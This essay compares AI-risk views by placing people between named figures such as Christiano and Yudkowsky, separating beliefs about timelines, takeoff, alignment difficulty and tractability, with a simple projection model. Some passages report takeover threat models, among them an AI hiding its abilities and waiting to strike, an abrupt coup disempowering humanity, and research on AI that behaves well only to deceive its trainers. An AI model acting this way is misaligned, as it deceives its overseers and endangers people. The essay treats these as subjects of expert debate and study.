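# Scales that place people between two named figures, and the separate beliefs about AI danger they merge

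## What it means to place yourself between two people

People who discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how large they are. Some researchers expect that machines far more capable than humans would kill everyone or take control permanently. Others think the idea is silly. A common quick way to find out where someone stands is to ask which of two well-known participants in the argument they are closer to, as in "Are you nearer to Paul Christiano or to Eliezer Yudkowsky?" This kind of question is a person-anchored scale. Respondents place themselves between two named people, called anchors, who mark the ends of the scale.

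Four names recur in these comparisons. Yudkowsky, introduced by the host of the podcast Conversations with Coleman as a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is close to certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anybody built it soon. Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, and went on to head safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Yann LeCun ran AI research at Facebook (now Meta), which he left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*. In June 2023 he told reporters that an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree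 on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, uses Yampolskiy and LeCun to mark the two ends of expert opinion.

The plainest reading of "closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky" is that the person thinks a catastrophe is less likely than Yudkowsky does. That shouldn't reassure a listener, because Christiano also thinks the risk is substantial. The first agreement listed in Christiano's 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". In 2023 Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book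 with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The speaker may also have meant that they expect AI to improve gradually, or that they think well of current safety research, without having a particular probability in mind. Or they may have meant much less than the listener assumes. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one person recalls having said "yeah I agree with Paul" and explains that they meant only the predictions in one of Christiano's posts, not all his views. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, includes a note that many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI are messy and still imprecise, so a scale between the two is not well defined either.

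### Recorded uses

People mostly ask each other this question in conversation, and few literal uses appear in writing. The clearest is in a June 2025 podcast interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Hinton said LeCun believes that people will build obedient machines and stay in control, while Yudkowsky is confident that AI will wipe everyone out if anybody builds it. He called both positions extreme. When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked which of them he would bet on, Hinton replied that the probability was "in between", that he did not know where, and that he often says 10 to 20%, based on gut feeling.

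Without the number, that answer would be nearly uninformative. In another interview, which Fortune reported, Hinton said the chance of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. "In between" covers that whole range. His 10 to 20% is much nearer to LeCun's end than to the middle, which nobody could have worked out from the words alone. His reason for hope is more informative than his position. He thinks people are ingenious, and that enough research with enough resources may produce machines that never want to harm anyone. Someone else could give the same 10 to 20% because they expect the machines to turn out harmless with no special effort, and would draw quite different conclusions about what to fund.

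The writer Scott Alexander used a much narrower version in 2026. In *My AI Opinions*, he sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Both are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and the comparison covers only when AI will reach a given level of ability. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI drew a similar scale for the same subject in the group's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Barnett called the two of them the "two poles" of opinion within the group, but conceded that even the more aggressive pole might look tame beside the expectations of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. A scale of this kind may therefore leave out people whose views fall outside the range between the two figures.

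Other uses are looser. Speaking to TIME, LeCun contrasted his own view with that of "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world", using the name for a type of person. *An AI Realist Manifesto* puts "Doomers" led by Yudkowsky on one side, "Foomers" including LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman on the other, and its author in a third, more reasonable position. The two groups differ over whether to build AI cautiously or eagerly, which is a preference about action rather than a forecast. The label "Foomers" is also confusing, because "foom" usually means a sudden leap to superhuman ability, which Yudkowsky, one of the "Doomers", expects.

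People also commonly describe two camps within AI safety. The Yudkowsky camp assigns a very high probability to doom and expects a very fast rise from human-level to superhuman AI, while the Christiano camp is more moderate on both. Each name stands for a pair of beliefs, so someone who agrees with one camp on the first and the other camp on the second has no obvious place on a scale between them.

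Polls can use descriptions instead of names. Respondents to *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025) explained their votes by referring to a numbered list of descriptions; one reported being closest to number 16, "Make AI progress very slow (heavily regulate it)". Anyone can look up what 16 stands for, which takes less reading than finding out what "Yudkowsky" stands for.

### Four beliefs behind one answer

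At least four separate beliefs can move a person along such a scale.

Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of ability. Alexander defines that level as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. MIRI's researchers wrote in *The Problem* in 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. These timelines are fairly close, allowing for the different definitions. Yet Alexander's overall probability of doom is 20%, while MIRI is the institution most closely associated with the pessimistic end.

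Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alexander's median estimate for the time between the AI just described and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years, with a 25% chance of less than one. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by any historical standard. He seems to have changed his view of how likely this is, since a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports from a recent conversation that he now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. LeCun's confidence also appears to rest partly on his view of takeoff speed. According to a comment on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he has said that a "hard takeoff" is "utterly impossible", although the commenter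 could not tell whether he had ever claimed that the threat was zero.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is, technically, to make a highly capable AI reliably act as intended. Opinions range from Yudkowsky's to that of the researcher Quintin Pope, who said in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that alignment "has been basically solved".

Tractability is how far feasible research or policy could lower the danger. It is easy to confuse with alignment difficulty because an easy technical problem is usually tractable, but it also depends on policy and on whether anyone will do the work. Alexander estimates that the difference between an excellent, well-resourced alignment team and a mediocre, rushed one changes the probability of doom by 20 percentage points. He gives a 15% chance that negotiations over a pause in AI development would succeed if the United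 States decided today that it wanted one and approached China. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also considers "Don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy.

These beliefs influence one another. Someone who comes to expect AI next year will probably also lower their hopes for a treaty. But a person can change any one of these beliefs and keep the rest without contradiction. A person could expect superhuman AI by 2028 and agree with Pope that making it behave is easy. Some people hold the reverse combination. A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* publicly states long timelines, and wishes that someone more prominent would do so while also saying that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Another person might think alignment is close to hopeless technically and still regard the danger as tractable, because they expect governments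 to agree to stop.

Takeoff speed can also vary on its own, and *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* explains why it changes what people should do even if the danger stays the same. If takeoff is fast, the risks will look no more obvious later than they do now, so people should get on with the hard technical questions. If it is slow, the situation will look very different by the time it becomes critical, so more effort should go to building up governance and institutions.

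Even experts merge these beliefs when they argue in public. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in the Munk Debates series on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary, criticizes all four debaters and the moderator for repeatedly arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models could lead to it. Neither point settles whether the threat is existential. The commentary points out that nobody would question the term "existential threat" if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123.

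### Probability, conditions and questions that ask two things

The probability of catastrophe, usually shortened to p(doom), is a fifth quantity that depends on the other four. It is a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not there are similar past events to count. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a mid-2026 interview, Shapira explains the idea through prediction markets, where people bet on things that have never happened before and some of them turn out to be good at it.

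Shapira also shows that someone's position between two people can be a poor guide to their probability of doom. He says that he agrees with Yudkowsky "on just about everything of import", which would place him very close to Yudkowsky on the scale, but his own probability is 50% by 2050. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander ranked well-known people by their probabilities, with Yudkowsky above 90% and Christiano at 10 to 20%. Part of Shapira's distance from Yudkowsky may come from the date, since a catastrophe in 2060 would not count towards the 50%. Even so, a listener who knew only that the two agreed would have guessed far too high. Some figures that look like probabilities of doom also measure something else. When Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse, he meant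 the expected share of humanity's potential that would be lost, not the chance of any single event.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In symbols, P(doom | pause) is the probability of doom given a pause, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

P(doom) = P(pause) × P(doom | pause) + P(no pause) × P(doom | no pause)

Alexander held a p(doom) of 20% before he thought a pause realistic, and he now gives a good pause a 40% chance. If a pause removed all danger, the total would fall to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. He doesn't lower it that far, because pauses are more likely in worlds that were going well anyway and because a pause mostly postpones the danger. His best guess is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% overall, and he rounds both to 20%. If those figures were 22% and 18%, for example, the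 probability of doom given a pause would be (18 − 0.6 × 22) ÷ 0.4, or 12%. So a stated "20%" could mean 22%, 18% or 12%, depending on what the listener assumes about a pause.

The same arithmetic defines tractability exactly as the gap between the probability of doom if people do little and the probability if they do a lot. One person might think the chance is 30% whatever anyone does. Another might think it is 40% if people do little and 20% if they do a lot, and consider the two equally likely. Both would report 30%, but only the second has a reason to work on the problem.

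Survey designers call a question double-barrelled if it covers two things but allows only one answer. For example, a worker with good pay and terrible hours cannot answer "Are you happy with your pay and your hours?" The two-camp version of the Christiano–Yudkowsky scale has the same defect. A person who expects a very fast takeoff and a good outcome agrees with Yudkowsky about speed but is more hopeful than Christiano about the outcome. Answering "halfway" would describe neither belief.

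Any such scale is useful to the extent that a listener can work out the respondent's beliefs from the answer. Alexander's remark about Lifland and Kokotajlo does well here because it specifies the belief in question and anyone can look up the two forecasts. "Closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky" could be as informative only if speaker and listener both knew what the two men think about timelines, takeoff, alignment and tractability, and the speaker stood at about the same point between them on each.

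## What the people at the ends disagree about

Whether a listener can infer someone's beliefs from "closer to Christiano" depends on what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. Both have written about their disagreements at length, so their scale is the easiest to separate into individual beliefs.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano wrote "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" as a reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. The reply lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and the agreements cover a good part of the pessimistic case. Christiano expects AI systems to end up wildly superhuman, and he thinks people would have very little chance of controlling a world that contained incredibly powerful unaligned ones. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world would more likely become unrecognizable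 within years than decades, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also agrees that the catastrophe might be an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity to resist, and that no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He doesn't count on humanity to rise to the challenge either. He was 50-50 about that in 2019, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

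Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most clearly about takeoff. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a discussion with Christiano, part of a series MIRI published. He accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they will have nearly as much effect. He compares them to the Wright brothers' prototypes, which were far worse at flying than the Flyer, and to chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. He also argues that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would bide its time for fear of being caught, while one that could hide everything would strike. He thought regulation would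 keep early systems from showing up much in economic statistics, and his central expectation was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so usefulness should rise more smoothly this time. Yudkowsky replied that humans prove a fairly small change to a chimpanzee brain can produce ability in many new domains at once, and that developers could run into a similar change. On this view, Christiano's explanation may remove a reason to expect a jump, but it gives no reason to expect smoothness. That seems a fair criticism, though one case from evolution is also weak support for Yudkowsky's confidence.

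By 2022 Christiano was also arguing that training selects against AI systems that hide their abilities, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things. He concludes that before an AI can build molecular machines that overpower humanity, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. He also rejects the idea that "smart enough to improve itself" is a threshold. He thinks AI gets gradually better at research, and that once it can double the pace of AI research it can also greatly speed up alignment research, so his belief about takeoff shapes his belief about the outcome.

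Timelines are harder to infer from this pair. Christiano's essay claims that a slower takeoff means a larger impact sooner, even though "slow takeoff" sounds like "late AI", because weaker systems change the world before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. The claim holds only if the date of superintelligence is fixed, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact at a later date. In the comments on his 2022 post, Christiano guessed about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Yudkowsky's timeline is harder to determine. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion thread that followed the series, Christiano contrasted his own habit of giving probabilities with "bailing" on the grounds that the future is hard to predict.

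They also disagree about how much people can learn before it is too late. Christiano accepts that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn from experiments before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the first claim with the claim that such experiments teach nothing. Researchers can, for instance, build toy models of alignment failures and study in advance whether an AI behaves well only to deceive its trainers. Yudkowsky often compares training to natural selection, which produced humans who don't pursue what evolution selected them for. Christiano prefers to compare it to animal breeding. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and obedience, people would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, though this might not hold if their abilities were far greater. He worries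 that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to run the experiments. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only a little harder.

Both men expected governments to handle AI badly. In MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky predicts that governments won't prepare for AI, coordinate around it or otherwise handle it competently. His writings from that period discuss a "pivotal act", a drastic step that an AI developer takes with the help of its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The notorious example is melting all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Christiano considers the idea misguided because a company with that much power could dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary policy influence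 is unlikely to work, but he gives it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

Yudkowsky's message has since changed. He now wants a global shutdown of the research field, and wants humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence before anyone proceeds. A respondent who placed themselves next to him on policy in 2021 and does so again today has endorsed two very different plans.

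Christiano and Yudkowsky differ partly in how confident they are. Christiano repeatedly calls Yudkowsky's claims "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and on several points, such as whether AI can become powerful by imitating human thought, he finds Yudkowsky's position plausible but objects to the certainty. In the 2022 thread he attributed their disagreement to moderate differences in how they think and large differences in how they communicate. Yudkowsky looks for strong regularities that should hold in every plausible future, while Christiano imagines many futures and reports how often something happens in them. One reader of the conversations wondered what was at stake, since both seemed to agree that alignment is very hard and to disagree mainly about what the world looks like shortly before the end.

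### The mathematics bet

Both wanted to test their views against near-term events. In autumn 2021 Yudkowsky was already counting individual AI results as evidence for one side or the other. In a further conversation with Christiano, he counted one result in October as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he thought that EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games, might flatly falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

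Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding a proper bet. Yudkowsky named some developments he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect there ever to be many such programmers, and he expected people to face the alignment problem before anyone trained such a model. He was happy to bet on another of Yudkowsky's examples, that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended, but Yudkowsky could have collected on that bet only when the end was already close.

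They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than 8% to an AI winning a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where the credit that one forecaster gains over the other is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened:

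Gold medal: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No gold medal: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

After a gold medal, an observer who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, if this were the only evidence. Christiano thought it was also reasonable to update much less, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems, under the same exam rules as human contestants and without tools or internet access. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Google announced the same score. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*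 noted that Christiano had confirmed it.

So Yudkowsky won, although both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and the probability he was held to was only 16%. When they made the bet, a commenter said that most people working in deep learning would probably give a higher probability than either of them. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, since he wanted Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

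The medal was also partly luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. Both companies' models solved the other five, which were no harder than problems AI had solved before. Neither solved the sixth, one of the three hardest since 2000 as rated by the US team's coach. Christiano had written that, with four contests to try, one would probably be fairly easy. He therefore made a separate forecast of 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never took him up on it.

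Christiano had also written down in advance how losing would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reportedly now gives a slow takeoff a 40% chance, which fits this, though later events could explain it just as well. He expected to learn little about whether progress is continuous in areas where many companies compete, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The bet had no bearing on how hard alignment is. After it ended, one commenter admitted losing track of what the disagreement had been about, and recalled that people seemed to conflate long timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano appeared to believe in both.

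### Prosers and Poets

A critical review of Christiano's post appeared in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument has taken place. The reviewer places Christiano and Yudkowsky in opposite directions along an axis that has no agreed name, and calls the two camps "prosers" and "poets". Prosers are named after prosaic alignment, the attempt to make AI safe by extending the techniques that developers already use. They tend to be more optimistic, expect a slow takeoff and value experiments. Poets tend to be more pessimistic, expect a fast takeoff and value theory, in the hope of solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Each label therefore covers three things, though the reviewer adds that almost nobody is a purist about any of them.

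The reviewer also summarized the analysis in a comment on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, saying that Christiano's objections come from takeoff speed, the attitude to prosaic alignment, and a "metadebate" about what kinds of argument deserve to be taken seriously, which isn't a belief about AI. The reviewer has some sympathy for Christiano in the metadebate and agrees that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims with only vague arguments. The reviewer then raises a point of Yudkowsky's that Christiano doesn't answer. If rocket designers overlook something important, the rocket is far more likely to explode than to turn out wonderfully fuel-efficient, so uncertainty about AI should make people more worried.

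The reviewer sides with the Poets but doesn't share all their beliefs. The reviewer thinks today's AI lacks several key properties of human thinking and that finding them will take breakthroughs, and so expects longer timelines than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does. The reviewer is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, both because of the extra time and because of confidence in the reviewer's own research programme.

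The review also has a small piece of mathematics that shows why "smooth" and "slow" are different claims. Christiano had earlier described AI progress with a hyperbola, the curve that results when ability x grows in proportion to its own square. With a constant k for the strength of the feedback,

dx/dt = kx², so x = 1 ÷ (k(T − t))

where T is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. The curve is smooth all the way there. From any level x, the time remaining is 1 ÷ (kx). The reviewer proposes two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in mundane ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, with actual progress following whichever is higher. Suppose that the first curve has ten years to go when the second one overtakes it, and that k is ten times larger for the second. Ability doesn't jump at the crossing, but only one year now remains. Someone could agree with Christiano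 that progress will be continuous and still expect a takeoff as sudden as Yudkowsky does.

The theory end of the experiment-to-theory scale is named after Yudkowsky, but he doesn't hold that position. He rejected both the name "Poet" and the description, and the reviewer amended the text to call him only a "sort-of Poet". He thinks nobody can solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that their good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But he doesn't believe that paper solutions will work either, and he thinks guessing the answer remains impossibly hard even with some safe experiments to help.

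### LeCun, Bengio and the Munk debate

Hinton's interviewer offered LeCun and Yudkowsky as the two ends of the scale. In the Munk debate, LeCun and the AI researcher Mitchell faced Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and the physicist Tegmark. *Munk AI debate* and von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) report their positions, and who agrees with whom changes from one question to the next.

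| | When might AI match or pass humans? | Do large language models lead there? | Is AI an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Tegmark | Possibly in 5–20 years | They are a large part of the reason to think so | Yes |
| LeCun | Possibly in 5–20 years | No, but other machine learning could, such as his own research | No, because people will keep it under control |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | No, and neither does LeCun's research | No, the idea is ungrounded speculation |

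LeCun agrees with Bengio in the first column and with Mitchell in the other two, though his reasons there differ from hers. Because the debaters kept returning to timelines and language models, LeCun and Mitchell looked like allies in a dispute about whether powerful AI is coming, although LeCun thinks it is. Bengio even nearly conceded that the worry depends on dangerous AI arriving within 20 years.

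*Munk AI debate* agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but still puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%. It traces its disagreement with LeCun to one technical question. LeCun believes he knows, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, while *Munk AI debate* argues that the same design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests with callous disregard for humanity. Some of LeCun's other arguments depend on this belief. For instance, he says that good people's powerful AIs will stop bad people's, which assumes that someone knows how to make a good AI.

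The debaters also answered from different standpoints. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to acknowledge the risk to solve it. The commentary compares this with fire in a city. To an outside observer, fires that spread from street to street don't seem like much of a problem, because the fire department prevents them, but the fire chief thinks about them constantly. LeCun and Bengio could in principle have agreed on every probability, with and without precautions, and still voted differently on the motion.

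One number from the evening was misreported in the same way. Von Wendt's summary listed Bengio's probability of an existential risk as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to correct it. The figure was an estimate of whether superhuman AI will exist, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The voting system broke down, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. A shift that small may be noise. The vote also couldn't show which argument had changed people's minds, since a listener newly persuaded that AI is far off and one newly persuaded that it is easy to control would both have switched to "no".

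In *Munk Debate on AI*, a reader who returned to the debate in October 2025 noticed the same split between LeCun and Mitchell. Mitchell's position rests entirely on superhuman AI being too far off to take seriously now. The reader would have preferred a second speaker who believed, and would argue, that such AI could easily be made safe. LeCun has continued to criticize language models since. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he says they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, deep reasoning and planning. These are all capabilities, so the list is evidence for his view of language models but isn't evidence about whether their successors will obey. According to someone who followed Mitchell's interviews after the debate, she has allowed that existential risk is possible but gives it a lower priority than other problems.

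The scale changes again if Yudkowsky replaces Bengio at the far end. Bengio was defending the claim that a threat exists. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% can agree with him entirely, but that estimate is far below Yudkowsky's.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two widely read publications from April 2025 supplied another pair of poles. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which superintelligent AI causes human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects that AI will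 start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will make most claims about what AI can't do irrelevant.

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two sides together, wrote the first draft.

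Most of what the two sides agree on depends on whether "strong AGI" exists. By this they mean artificial general intelligence that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. Industries adopt it slowly, and when it takes over one part of a job, something else becomes the bottleneck. If strong AGI did arrive within the next decade, both sides agree that nothing about it would be normal. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether and when it will arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They think it would need a long feedback loop with the real world, and they expect humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least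 50 years.

Even near-term test results don't separate the two groups. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on all the capability benchmarks that the leading companies were citing in 2025. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. They disagree about how well high scores predict performance in real work. Benchmark records therefore give little indication of which side is right, and the authors said they were working on measures that would better distinguish the two views.

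The "2027" in the title is not the authors' central forecast. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen published the scenario, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. In the joint statement they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033. The anchor had moved two to four years later within seven months, and the people who make it up were up to five years apart. Mistaking the date in their more recent scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", for a new forecast would be a worse error, because the scenario describes what the team thinks should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's account of the scenario, which was published in 2026, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment.

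The two groups are surprisingly close on policy. Both want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and governments to build enough expertise to follow developments. Both consider a secret burst of rapid AI improvement dangerous. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should control critical systems on its own. Their remaining disagreement is about what happens later. Kapoor and Narayanan trust controls other than alignment to help manage the consequences. "AI 2027" expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and so treats alignment as essential.

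The choice of pair therefore determines which belief an answer is mostly about. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about takeoff and what experiments can teach, while LeCun and Bengio disagree mainly about how hard it is to keep AI under control. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" differ mainly on when strong AGI will come, if it does. People at the end of one scale can be on the opposite side of another. LeCun told the Munk audience that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, so he is much closer to Kokotajlo than to Narayanan on timelines. Kapoor and Narayanan are at the calm end of their own pairing, but they think alignment is unsolved and warn against trusting any AI system too far, so on that question they are closer to Bengio than to LeCun.

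## What is lost when several beliefs become one position

A listener can't fully recover four beliefs from a single position on a scale, whichever two people mark its ends. How much they can recover depends on the formula that combines the beliefs into one number, and on whether people who share one belief tend to share the rest.

### From four beliefs to one number

The list b represents a person's view with four numbers, for timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and tractability, in that order. Each number runs from 0 for the most reassuring answer to 1 for the most alarming. A 1 for timelines means the person expects AI very soon, and a 1 for tractability means they think nothing people could do would lower the danger much. The lists A and B represent the views of the two anchors in the same way.

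The points on the straight line through the anchors are A + t(B − A), where t is 0 at A and 1 at B. An ideal respondent would report the point on this line that lies nearest to their own view. The squared distance from b to a point on the line is

|b − A − t(B − A)|² = |b − A|² − 2t (b − A)·(B − A) + t²|B − A|²

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |B − A|² is the sum of the squared differences between the anchors. The distance is smallest where the derivative with respect to t is zero, which gives

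t = (b − A)·(B − A) ÷ |B − A|²

Mathematicians call this the projection of b onto the line. It also determines which figure a person is closer to. The squared distance to A minus the squared distance to B equals (2t − 1)|B − A|², which is positive whenever t is above 0.5. So for an ideal respondent, "closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano" means only that t is above 0.5.

The ideal respondent in this model knows their own beliefs exactly, knows what both anchors think, and counts every belief the same way each time. Real people don't do this calculation in their heads. They fall short in all three respects and may be quite wrong about the anchors, so their answers will usually carry less information than the ideal respondent's.

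With two imaginary anchors, A = (0, 0, 0, 0) and B = (1, 1, 1, 1), t is the average of the four numbers. Maria expects AI soon and a fast takeoff, but she thinks alignment is easy and that people can do a lot to lower the danger. Tom expects AI to come late and improve slowly, but he thinks alignment is close to hopeless and that no feasible policy would help.

Maria: b = (1, 1, 0, 0), so t = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

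Tom: b = (0, 0, 1, 1), so t = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

They disagree as much as possible about every belief, yet both answer "halfway." Their views are 2 apart, as far apart as the anchors. Someone who is moderate about everything, with 0.5 on all four beliefs, would also answer "halfway."

The answer also depends on how much each belief counts. Suppose people care especially about timelines and triple that entry, so that it runs from 0 to 3. B becomes (3, 1, 1, 1), Maria's view becomes (3, 1, 0, 0), and Tom's stays the same.

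Maria: t = (9 + 1) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83

Tom: t = (1 + 1) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.17

Because the formula squares the stretch, timelines now count nine times as much as any other belief. If people instead took an ordinary average in which timelines counted three times as much, Maria would score 0.67 and Tom 0.33. Either way, Maria now looks like an ally of B and Tom like an ally of A, although neither has changed their mind. The question doesn't specify the weights, and respondents rarely mention the ones they chose.

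A scale between two anchors weights each belief by how far apart the anchors are on it. If they are 0.8 apart on takeoff speed and only 0.2 apart on timelines, a change of mind about takeoff speed moves a respondent four times as far as an equal change about timelines. A belief that both anchors share has no effect on the position. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected governments to handle AI badly, so a respondent's hopes for governments would hardly affect their position between the two, even if those hopes were the main reason for their optimism.

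Some views don't fit between the anchors. The formula can give a t below 0 or above 1, as it probably would for LeCun on a scale from Christiano to Yudkowsky. The reviewer who sorted people into Prosers and Poets sides with the Poets but expects longer timelines than either man. That position is some distance from the line, and the projection discards that distance.

### When one number is enough

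This would matter little if people like Maria and Tom were rare. Perhaps nearly everyone who expects AI soon also expects a fast takeoff, a hard alignment problem and few remedies. If so, a listener could guess each of a person's beliefs quite well from their place on a single scale.

The usual measure of how far two beliefs go together is their correlation, r. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step from person to person and 0 if there is no such tendency. It is negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. From the correlations, statisticians can calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of the beliefs that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Suppose that there are k beliefs, that each has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and that every pair has the same positive correlation r. The first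 principal component then weights all the beliefs equally, and its share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

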